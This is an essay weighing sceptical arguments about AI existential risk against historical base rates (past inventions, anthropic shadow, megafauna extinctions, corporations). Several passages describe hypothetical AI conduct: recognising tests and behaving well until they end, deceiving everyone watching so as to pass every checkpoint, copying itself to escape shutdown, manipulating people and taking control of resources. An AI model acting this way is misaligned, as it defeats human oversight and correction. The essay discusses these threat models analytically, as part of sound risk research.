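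AI also differs from these cases in how far people can trust a test. When Chrysler moved its clocks forward, the security system failed just as it would have on the real date, because it could not detect the test. CFCs likewise behaved the same whether or not scientists were measuring them. A sufficiently capable AI might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, which would remove the early warnings that helped in the other cases.

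### Whether AI will offer chances to intervene

Many sceptics think that people will have plenty of opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and set it out more carefully than its supporters usually do. It grants that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, might one day exist and have goals that conflict with ours. But before such a system could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints:

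- building it at all
- giving up control of the resources it needs
- creating a fully automated economy
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
- failing to switch it off once it became threatening

People can intervene at each of these, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version when he said that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to keep them alive. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (He has since called AI an existential risk, though he worries more about misuse.)

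Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are close to useless. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, and hack into military networks without anyone granting it access. It would expect an attempt to shut it down and could copy itself elsewhere first. Power grids and banks might also depend on it so heavily by then that switching it off would do enormous damage.

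This reply relies heavily on how it defines the AI. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could, unsurprisingly, stop them from shutting it down. But real systems may be very good at some of these skills and bad at others. The sceptic's best hope is that the first AI to resist correction does it badly, because a clumsy attempt to escape would be the kind of visible early harm that helped people deal with damage to the ozone layer.

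Having several checkpoints is also less reassuring if one failure can defeat them all. If there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous system, the chance of the system getting past them all is about 0.03%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the system can deceive everyone watching, and so get past all five, the risk is slightly over 5%, more than 150 times as high. Thomas says that Y2K was worrying for a similar reason, since one fault could make many systems fail at the same time. Computer systems turned out to depend on each other less than people had feared, and a sceptic may hope that the same is true of the checkpoints. But unlike the two-digit date, a deceptive AI system could look for ways past them.

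Swoboda and colleagues consider the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build a system, more promising. It requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. They doubt that either will happen. New abilities have appeared in AI models without developers predicting them, and tools for explaining what happens inside a model can give plausible but misleading answers. As for agreement, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, no leading laboratory joined.

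The comparison with 1974 is uncomfortable for sceptics because Berg's letter asked for a pause and got one, while the companies addressed by the 2023 letter carried on. But Berg was asking a small group of academic colleagues to postpone a few experiments, and several signatories were giving up work of their own, whereas the 2023 letter asked competing companies to stop making their main product. A sceptic might say that those companies hadn't yet seen any damage that would justify stopping, and that governments didn't agree to cut CFCs worldwide until the ozone hole had been discovered. That is a fair defence of the companies' decision in 2023, but it also means that this checkpoint may work only if a dangerous system does visible harm while people can still correct it.

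## What an unbroken record of survival shows

Every prediction of human extinction so far has failed, and this is the sceptic's premise that sounds hardest to dispute. David Rode replies that people can only ever observe such forecasts failing. If people on 999 of a thousand planets like ours had wiped themselves out with some invention, the people on the last planet would have the same unbroken record that we have, and some of them would probably argue that the pessimists had always been wrong.

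This selection effect is hard to deny. The dispute is over whether it makes the record worthless as evidence.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate a risk from its past frequency will underestimate it if the catastrophe could have prevented them from existing. Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose the chance of such an eruption in a given period is 50%, and the chance that humanity survives one is 10%.

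Now apply those numbers to 1,000 planets. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and people survive on all 500. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of them, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is

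PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The gap grows as the catastrophe gets deadlier. If nobody could survive it, Q is zero, and no inhabited planet has such a catastrophe in its past, however common they are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to exterminate humanity. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of disasters that survivors can't see.

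They think the problem affects poorly understood hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from evidence on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere can help, because an asteroid hitting the Moon or a star exploding in another galaxy would leave people alive to observe it.

Ćirković and colleagues also apply the argument to particle colliders. Physicists had been reassured that the Earth and the Moon had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival offers no reassurance about a disaster that would kill everyone, since nobody would be left to observe it. On their view, the white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano studied should be better evidence about black holes, because astronomers could have noticed if those stars had disappeared.

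If this is right, premise 3 of the sceptic's argument is much weaker. Q would be zero for an invention that killed everyone, so our survival so far would be no evidence of how likely the next invention is to do the same.

### Why survival still counts

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that this is a mistake, and he seems to be right. Suppose you walk across a large field and then learn that the army may have mined it. You couldn't have observed yourself being killed by a mine, but you should still think the field probably has few mines, because you would probably be dead if it had a lot.

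Thomas makes the point with two characters, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill studies the Earth's history and finds that no eruption has ever ended life there. She could have discovered the opposite, so nobody would object if she concluded that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows all the same facts about the Earth, and being Jack rather than Jill has no bearing on volcanoes. So if Jill can draw that conclusion from the facts, Jack can too.

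The 5.5 is wrong because it ignores the fact that a dangerous planet will have unusually few survivors. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors will have seen unusually few eruptions, but they leave out the same fact when they treat the past as a bad guide. Suppose Jack's record shows one eruption in eleven periods, and he is deciding whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. The chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%.

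| Evidence | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower chance, by 281 to 1 |
| Survivors have seen exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | The higher chance, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | The lower chance, by 72 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow, which favours the higher chance, but the first row outweighs it. The final ratio of 72 to 1 is the same as Jack would get from a coin that had landed heads once in eleven tosses, with nobody's survival at stake. The two effects always cancel in this way, so Jack can treat the frequency he observes like any other. Thomas describes the error as a form of base-rate neglect.

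The same reasoning applies to disasters that nobody could survive. In that case Jack's record must show no eruptions at all, and he is like someone who has watched a coin land tails every time. After a thousand tosses, that person should be confident that the coin is very unlikely to land heads.

Thomas has a good example to show why this is compatible with the earlier complaint that sceptics' lists suffer from survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, it is no evidence for the diet that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If he randomly picks ten young people who eat the diet and all of them reach 100, that is excellent evidence. The Pessimists Archive resembles the first study, while humanity's survival is closer to the second if Jill's view is right.

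Some people still resist this. A discussion under *ssa rejects anthropic shadow too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one way to save the shadow: think of yourself as a random pick from only those people who live after the danger has passed. Everyone in that group has survived, so surviving provides no evidence. One participant calls this an odd choice, partly because the same person would count surviving a future cold war as evidence after refusing to count the last one. The wider question is also open. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), on a related problem in physics, describes a continuing dispute over whether to treat our existence as evidence or assume it from the start. Thomas also says that his analysis depends on contested choices about when to match one's beliefs to known chances.

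### Disasters that leave witnesses

Both sides of that dispute can use evidence from disasters that don't kill everyone. If humanity had survived a very dangerous past by luck, there should be signs of narrow escapes. The Toba eruption is the usual candidate, since some researchers think it cut the human population to about a thousand. But Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, point out that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, and that most great ape species show no collapse in numbers at that time. So our ancestors don't seem to have survived against enormous odds.

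For technology, the equivalent evidence is accidents and near misses, such as the false missile warnings of the Cold War. A sceptic who counts only the absence of extinction ignores this evidence, which we can interpret without a theory of observers.

The selection effect also doesn't hide every existential catastrophe. If an earlier technology had taken control of humanity's future but left people alive, they could have noticed. The absence of any such takeover is therefore ordinary evidence for the sceptic's view. Its strength depends on how many past technologies could have taken control, so those that couldn't, such as railways, don't add to it.

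### What no extinctions in n inventions imply

Suppose, then, that the record of survival is good evidence. How low a risk does it support?

Rode and Fischbeck collected 48 expired forecasts, but these weren't independent, because many were predictions that the same climate would kill everyone during the same few decades. If they had been independent and each had had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance that all 48 would fail would be about 0.6%, so we could be fairly sure that the typical risk was below 10%. If each had had a 1% chance, all 48 would still fail about 62% of the time. Since we lived through those decades only once, it makes more sense to count the dangers than the people who warned about them.

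Statisticians have a quick method for this kind of problem, the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n trials, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on its probability (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009, *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*). After 81 trials the limit is about 3.7%.

That gives a ceiling, but a forecaster usually wants an expected risk. This requires a prior, which sets out how plausible each possible level of risk was before any cases came in. A uniform prior treats every level from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. A Jeffreys prior is also symmetrical, but it puts more weight near the two ends, on the possibilities that such inventions are almost always fatal or almost never. In practice, the uniform prior works as if you had already seen one extinction and one survival, and the Jeffreys prior as if you had seen half of each. After n inventions and no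 extinctions, the expected risk from the next one is therefore

- 1/(2n + 2) with a Jeffreys prior
- 1/(n + 2) with a uniform prior.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) applies the first formula to the history of technology. He went through a timeline of inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about how they might cause something like extinction. Counting each of these separately gives a 0.6% risk that the next threatening invention will cause extinction within fifty years, which corresponds to 81 inventions. Grouping them into categories gives 5%, which corresponds to nine. A third method uses the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed so. That estimate is about seven, which gives a risk of 6.3%.

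| | 9 categories | 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk, Jeffreys prior | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Expected risk, uniform prior | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Risk at which survival so far had a 1% chance | 40% | 5.5% |

For the bottom row, Freitas-Groff finds the risk r for which (1 − r)ⁿ = 1%. If each of nine categories had carried a 40% risk of extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving all nine. The record therefore more or less rules out only risks above about 40%. That figure is not a forecast, but it shows that nine successes can prove little.

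Changing the prior roughly doubles the answer, and changing the count multiplies it by about eight, although the history is the same in every cell. There is no obviously right prior or count. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior among those meant to express ignorance, while Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior. A count of 81 would be right if each invention were a separate test. But if several kinds of bomb could kill everyone only by starting the same war, surviving all of them is more like passing one test.

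Each side could change the estimate by changing which inventions it counts. Both formulas assume that every invention on the list carried the same unknown risk, so they make sense only for inventions that could plausibly have killed everyone. A sceptic who added trains, electric light and a few hundred other inventions would make the estimated risk almost vanish, but would break that assumption. Someone worried about AI could instead insist that nothing in history resembles it. Then n is zero and both formulas give 50%, which is just the prior, without any historical evidence.

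Neither group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study can derive its risk estimate from this record alone. With a Jeffreys prior, the median sceptic's 0.12% would require a record of about 416 threatening inventions, all survived, while the worried group's 20% would require one and a half.

Freitas-Groff thinks superhuman AI may fit most obviously into this group of past cases, but he gives the group much less weight than the record of more intelligent species. He warns that his extinction estimates are probably too high and depend heavily on the prior, since nobody has ever observed a human extinction. A 50/50 prior is hard to defend, because few people would expect half of all threatening inventions to exterminate humanity before looking at any history.

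*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that have never happened, recommends using everything one knows to set the prior. It warns that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting advice, and that choosing one to be cautious may backfire when the result is used in a later decision. A sceptic might follow this advice by starting as if they had seen one extinction in a thousand earlier cases. Nine more survivals would then give a risk of 0.10%, and 81 would give 0.09%. Those figures are close to what the sceptics in the study believed, but they come almost entirely from the starting assumption, so the sceptic needs a reason other than the history of inventions for starting at one in a thousand.

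### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

The best reason to think that the natural risk of extinction is low is that humans have survived for so long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this to put an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, humans would have had about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, their cautious estimate of our species' age. With a risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. They conclude that the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the record is instead counted from the appearance of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

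They also checked whether a selection effect could have biased their limits. A species may need a long time to become able to date its own fossils, so any species that can do so would find that it has a long past. In their simplest model, allowing for this raised the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the process was. If extinction were very common, the few species that survived long enough to date their fossils would mostly be those that had developed quickly, and they would find a short past. The limits failed only if the process almost always took nearly the whole 200,000 years, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks no correction was needed. The limits also fit other evidence, since *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth only about once in six million years.

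Over fifty years, a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.06%, far below the 5% from nine categories of invention. A sceptic can argue that some of the resilience behind that record should also protect people from man-made dangers. People live in almost every environment on Earth, and *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. This is a good reason to doubt that a reactor accident or even a fairly bad engineered disease would wipe out humanity.

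Humanity's spread across many islands and deserts is a weaker reason for confidence about AI, because it protects against hazards that don't target people. An AI with the goal of removing people could pursue the survivors, and one that took control without killing anyone wouldn't need to pursue them.

The bigger difficulty is that our ancestors didn't face these hazards, so their survival doesn't show that we would survive them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, and they list artificial general intelligence among the technologies that people should be cautious about dismissing. The record still helps a little when technology only makes an old danger worse. For example, anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exterminating humanity this year must believe that modern conditions,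 such as air travel, have made the danger at least 14 times worse. An entirely new danger has no historical baseline for this kind of comparison.

They use nuclear war as an example of how quickly a new technology could push the risk of extinction above the old limits. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower estimate implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the most cautious limit on the risk from all natural causes combined. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, but the risk could be much smaller and still exceed the probable limits.

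*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on whether general intelligence helps a species survive, adds that even 300,000 years, the age suggested by older fossils, is a very short record by evolutionary standards. It grants that people, unlike other animals, can pass on knowledge of how to avoid disaster, but the same ability lets people develop and spread dangerous technologies quickly.

The age of the hazard therefore matters more than the age of the species. People have lived with nuclear weapons only since 1945, so the method that puts the annual risk of natural extinction below 1 in 87,000 can only put the annual risk of extinction from nuclear weapons below about 1 in 35. The method sets no limit on the risk from AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything, because there are no years of survival to count.

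## Comparing it with the record of more capable species and groups

Nobody has seen a human extinction, so any estimate of extinction risk based on past inventions depends heavily on what the forecaster assumed beforehand. The worried side's record does include extinctions, because many species have died out after a more capable one arrived, and people have counted them. But a sceptic can fairly apply the same tests to this record as to the list of false alarms: whether anyone picked the cases for their outcome, how many are independent, and how closely they resemble AI.

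### What happened when humans arrived

Most of the evidence comes from megafauna, the large animals that lived alongside early humans. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal weighing a tonne or more, only 11 of which survived the extinctions of roughly the last 50,000 years. Australia lost every land species of 50 kg or more.

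Scientists have argued for two centuries about whether people or the climate caused these extinctions. Svenning and colleagues blame people, though they admit that the question is still controversial. One of their reasons is that earlier ice ages brought similar swings in climate without wiping out the largest animals. The losses also came at different times in different places: mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia, over thousands of years beginning roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and only about 600 years ago in New Zealand. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014) found that the history of human settlement explained 64% of the variation in losses between regions, while the best model based on climate alone explained 20%.

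Freitas-Groff, who also made the estimates from past inventions, starts from the finding that about half of megafauna species died out after humans arrived. If AI affected humans the way humans affected megafauna, that would suggest a 50% chance of extinction. But humans aren't the only intelligent animals. Of the eight living species of great ape, only humans have driven another species to extinction, as far as he knows. He therefore divides the 50% by eight, which gives 6.25% for the average great ape. Dividing it instead by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

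The 6.25% figure averages one terrible case with seven harmless ones, so it suits someone who has no idea which ape AI will resemble. A worried person will say that an AI able to outdo people at science and strategy would obviously resemble humans, the apes that do science and strategy. Someone who is 50% sure of that, and who expects no extinctions otherwise, should estimate 25%.

Humans did the most damage where they turned up suddenly. According to Freitas-Groff, Australia and the Americas, which had no earlier humans, lost 62–80% of their megafauna, apparently because of people, while Africa and Eurasia lost only 11–26%. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay on what has caused mass deaths and extinctions, explains that animals in Africa and Eurasia had hundreds of thousands of years to evolve defences as humans and their ancestors became better hunters. Freitas-Groff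 sees a parallel with a fast "takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.

Both sides can cite this record. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, people may be more like African elephants than like the giant ground sloths of South America. People can also adapt through laws and engineering, which are much faster than natural selection, though whether they are fast enough depends on how quickly AI changes. But even 11% would be an alarming base rate for human extinction.

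### A record with one main culprit

Critics of the Pessimists Archive say it collects warnings because they turned out to be wrong. The worried side's record has a similar fault, since humans caused nearly all the extinctions in it, and people cite humans because of what they went on to do. An observer 300,000 years ago would have seen several kinds of large-brained ape and had little reason to expect that one of them would eventually use half the land on Earth.

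An observation selection effect makes this problem worse. Only a very successful species is likely to compile statistics on extinction, so any species that studies the question will find at least one intelligent species that succeeded: itself. Its success therefore can't show how often intelligent species succeed.

Humans reached Australia, the Americas and New Zealand thousands of years apart, and large animals disappeared each time. These losses are separate trials in one sense, but all of them involved the same species. They are therefore strong evidence about humans but much weaker evidence about intelligent newcomers in general.

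The answer also depends on which species one counts. Very few mammals weighing under 10 kg died out in the same period. Freitas-Groff estimates that if current threats continue, about 16% of all mammal species will die out within a century, which comes to 2% for each species of great ape. People are large and breed slowly, which would put them in the same group as mammoths. But slow breeding mainly endangers animals whose hunters kill them faster than they can reproduce, and it isn't obvious that people facing AI would be in that position.

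Freitas-Groff tries to widen the sample with invasive mammals, which needn't be especially clever but bring abilities that are new to a place. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eaters had no measurable effect. Neanderthals and other extinct humans might be a closer match for people facing AI, because they lived in much the same way as our ancestors. But nobody knows how many of these groups our ancestors drove to extinction, since the climate was also changing and some of the groups interbred with our ancestors.

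Most predators never cause an extinction. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, prey evolve defences, and when prey become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. To wipe out a species, a predator usually has to enter a place where the prey haven't adapted to it and be able to live on other food. Humans managed this because they ate almost anything, hunted in coordinated groups and used tools.

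These conditions seem a better guide to AI than a count of apes, because people can check them in advance. AI would be new to people, so it meets the first. It doesn't yet meet the second, because it depends on people for electricity and chips, as Blake Richards and his co-authors argued. Their argument for reassurance would no longer hold if machines came to run the power stations and chip factories, a change people could watch for.

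### Elephants, mice and libraries

AI Impacts pointed out that elephants don't dominate moths, and Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. If intelligence led to control, we would expect each species to rule the less intelligent ones, but we don't see that pattern.

One reply is that intelligence does help animals when something new arrives. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 extinct species with 291 living ones. The survivors' brains were 53% larger on average after allowing for body size and broad type of animal, and 14% larger after allowing fully for how closely the species were related. *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) found that, in six of the seven world regions studied, reptiles and amphibians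 introduced to new areas were more likely to establish themselves if they had large brains for their size.

But surviving in a new place is very different from dominating it. The study of mammals may even support the sceptic's view, because the cleverer animals were more likely to survive the arrival of humans, and humans would be the cleverest animals ever to meet a more capable newcomer.

A better reply drops the idea that power rises steadily with intelligence. Perhaps differences in intelligence hardly matter until a species can talk, plan together and build on its own inventions, and then they matter enormously. Chimpanzees and elephants never reached that point, so their failure to dominate other species wouldn't count against the argument. This seems plausible, but it leaves humans as the only species whose record supports the worry about AI.

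The objection about culture concerns what put humans past that point. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American who can have drinks brought from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered, saved and shared. Carlsmith notes that a human with no education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

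If so, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any person to outdo humanity, because no single person ever did what humanity has done. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which occupied a hundred thousand people for several years even though the famously brilliant John von Neumann worked on it.

People worried about AI can answer that it wouldn't start where Alice did, because it can read much of what people have written and many copies can work together. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, which would put it in an even stronger position than the argument from individual intelligence suggests. But she adds that what a person can do with this knowledge depends on being able to own things, sign contracts and hold jobs, and people may not let AI do these things. On this view, the danger depends less on how clever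 AI becomes than on how much people let it do, so this reassures the sceptic only if people are careful about what they allow.

### Designing one's successor

Carlsmith thinks a more important objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer how humans evolved or what humans came to want, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI and what powers they give it.

This objection weakens the analogy considerably, and it's also why many people worried about AI don't rely on the capability gap alone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers argue about AI risk, attributes to four speakers the argument that an intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable. It attributes to twelve the argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity, which already assumes that design has failed.

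Carlsmith replies that having some control over the process is different from having enough control over the result. People do breed and genetically modify animals, but those animals can't plan or learn as well as their breeders. History therefore contains no case of a designer either keeping or losing control of a more capable creation. The objection removes a precedent for worrying about AI, but it doesn't supply one for expecting AI to be safe. If good design removed nine-tenths of the danger, the 50% from the megafauna would become 5%, and the 6.25% would become about 0.6%. Nobody knows whether nine-tenths is the right fraction, and we can't estimate it from the record of the megafauna or of past technologies such as trains.

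### When the more capable party is human

Conquests avoid some of these problems because the losing side were people who, unlike mammoths, could plan, negotiate and make alliances against the newcomers. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels to the risks of superintelligent AI, cites Britain's colonisation of Australia. It also discusses the Scramble for Africa, in which European states negotiated with one another to divide the continent, and imposed borders and institutions with little regard for the people who lived there.

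A writer who sets out to find parallels will find them, but there are also counterexamples. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, and most of Africa was independent again within a century. The colonisers weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had better weapons, more ships and larger organisations, so these cases support Grace's view about where power comes from. The cases also suggest that a loss of control can be reversed if the weaker side can learn to do what the stronger side does. People could do this to some extent with AI because, as Grace points out, they will have the latest AI tools themselves. But if the gap lay in intelligence itself and kept growing, learning might not close it.

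Geoffrey Hinton has said that there are few examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones. The sceptic's best counterexamples are states and companies. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, answers that people already control nation states and large corporations, which combine the skills of so many individuals that they can do things no individual could. This control is imperfect, but people have mostly got these organisations to act for their benefit. Grace similarly rewrites the basic argument for AI risk with the word "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from human ones, seek power and are far more capable than any individual, yet few people expect them to exterminate humanity. She concludes that the argument proves too much unless it includes a reason why AI is different.

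*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that she picked too weak an example. The American and Chinese governments are a better test because they are much more powerful than any company. They are also a less comforting example, because governments have started wars and caused famines that killed millions of people.

A more basic difference from AI is that both kinds of organisation are made up of people. Carlsmith notes that human abilities limit what a corporation can do and human values help guide it. Its staff can leak documents, refuse orders or resign. The Soviet response to the false missile warning of 1983 depended partly on Stanislav Petrov's doubts. An organisation made up entirely of AI systems would have nobody like Petrov, unless people had managed to build similar doubts into the systems.

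Bowkis concedes that people have controlled these organisations only by using other organisations of similar power, as when one state imposes sanctions on another or the European Union passes laws against social media companies. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about peace between states. States deter each other with the damage they could do, which works only if they are roughly comparable in power. It isn't clear that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

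Bowkis's answer is to set AI systems against each other. In a method called debate, two equally capable models argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than getting away with one. He admits that people may not be able to judge a debate between very powerful models. So the record of states and companies supports presuming that AI can be managed, but mainly in a world with several AI systems of similar strength, at least some of which keep acting in their users' interests.

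### The two records side by side

Freitas-Groff uses each record to estimate the risk of extinction over fifty years. For the record of species, he has to guess how fast AI would act. He gives some weight to the possibility that AI would act as slowly as a new species, which would cause almost no extinctions in that time, and some to the possibility that fast computers would fit tens of thousands of years of human thinking into the fifty years.

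| Risk of extinction over fifty years | More capable species | Past inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0% | 0.6% |
| Highest estimate | 67% | 6.3% |
| Weighted average | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The highest figure for species is the share of megafauna genera, or groups of closely related species, that died out after humans arrived.

With an ordinary average, the record of more capable species looks 1.7 times as alarming as the record of past inventions. With a geometric mean, which gives less influence to a few very high estimates and more to very low ones, past inventions look over five times as dangerous as more capable species. Freitas-Groff also chose his weights partly by judgment. He calls the exercise rough, and his detailed section on species gives an average of 8.2%, but his summary gives 6.7%.

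How each record is counted affects the estimated risk much more than which record is used. Dividing the megafauna losses by 450 primates instead of eight great apes lowers the estimated risk by a factor of 56. Counting past inventions one by one instead of using his highest estimate lowers the risk from that record by a factor of ten. Someone who used the worried side's record but counted primates would get a lower risk than someone who used the sceptic's record but grouped inventions into nine categories.

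The two records are still not interchangeable, because the figure for inventions comes largely from a prior that treats extinction and survival alike, while the figure for species comes from actual extinctions, though of other animals. But the common view that the record of inventions is reassuring and that of species terrifying is much too simple.

### Extinction and loss of control

Freitas-Groff's reference classes also include asteroids, product defects and existing AI systems. Across all of them, his starting estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is well within the full range and the worried group's final estimate of 20% is slightly above it, although those forecasts ran to 2100 rather than 2070.

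He gets much higher figures for AI taking control of resources that humans now control, ranging from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16–26%. The difference surprised him, but the history of animals suggests a reason. A more capable species can take most of what another needs without driving it extinct. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) used DNA to reconstruct the past numbers of 139 living large species and found that 91% of them had declined, which a count of extinctions would not show. It estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years.

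For the same reason, the difficulty of exterminating humanity shouldn't reassure a sceptic much about loss of control. Freitas-Groff thinks AI confining people to Earth by force or manipulation could be ten times as likely as extinction. The study's definition of existential catastrophe excluded such futures, so its 0.12% figure doesn't cover them.

But 60% isn't the chance of a disaster either, because most of the figures behind it are shares of resources, not probabilities, and some describe arrangements that people are fairly happy with. Corporations hold more than half the world's assets, for instance, and government spending equals about 44% of the American economy. Freitas-Groff counts these as control by something more capable than an individual, but accepts that individuals often hand over their resources willingly. He also accepts that AI control could leave humanity better off,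 so he places the risk of existential catastrophe between his figures for extinction and those for control.

To narrow that down, we would need to know whether people could take the resources back. Citizens can vote out a government that spends 44% of national income, but gorillas in a well-run reserve cannot change who runs it, even if their numbers are growing.

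## Choosing between the two records or combining them

Companies sell AI as a product, but a sufficiently capable AI would also be a new kind of agent, so it could be classed with past inventions or with more capable species. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and an outcome may be common in some of them and rare in others. For example, a woman who smokes and swims every day could estimate her chance of living to 90 from the share of women, smokers or daily swimmers who reach that age, and those shares differ.

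### Rules for choosing a class

In *The Theory of Probability*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The woman's doctor should look at female smokers of her age instead of all women. But the doctor shouldn't narrow the class further to those who live on her street, because there would be too few of them for reliable statistics.

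The narrowest class that fits both descriptions of AI is inventions that are also more capable agents than their inventors, and there are no past examples. Reichenbach noticed that knowing how often something happens in each of two classes doesn't tell you how often it happens where they overlap. A drug could be safe for nearly all pregnant women and nearly all people with asthma, but dangerous for pregnant women with asthma. He advised collecting more cases from the overlap. Here, that means studying AI agents as they become more capable, which is sensible as long as the early ones can do only limited damage.

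Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, thought the class should be homogeneous, meaning that no relevant feature divides it into parts with different frequencies. He recommended the broadest homogeneous class, since it contains the most cases. The class of large animals that met humans isn't homogeneous, because far more of them died out where humans arrived suddenly than where the animals had evolved alongside them. The class of past inventions might not be homogeneous either. If inventions that pursue goals are more dangerous than the rest, they belong in a separate class, but we can't tell from the statistics whether they are, because hardly any past inventions pursued goals.

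Alan Hájek argues in "The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too" (2007) that every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions faces some version of the problem, so giving a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid it. A forecaster can feel 20% sure of catastrophe, but to explain why anybody should act on that number, the forecaster will probably have to mention similar cases, and so choose a class.

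Hájek's partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance of catastrophe given that AI is a new technology can then differ from the chance given that it is a more capable agent, without contradiction. He concedes that this doesn't settle which of the two to act on.

### "Reference class tennis"

In his 2010 blog post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the more practical complaint that some people choose a reference class, announce that they are taking the outside view, and treat any further argument as a sign of bias.

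Yudkowsky accepted that past cases can sometimes settle a forecast. If a student keeps planning to finish essays about ten days early but keeps finishing a day or two before the deadline, you should expect the same next time, whatever the student says about the new plan. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many draws. The forecast works because the new essay is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other.

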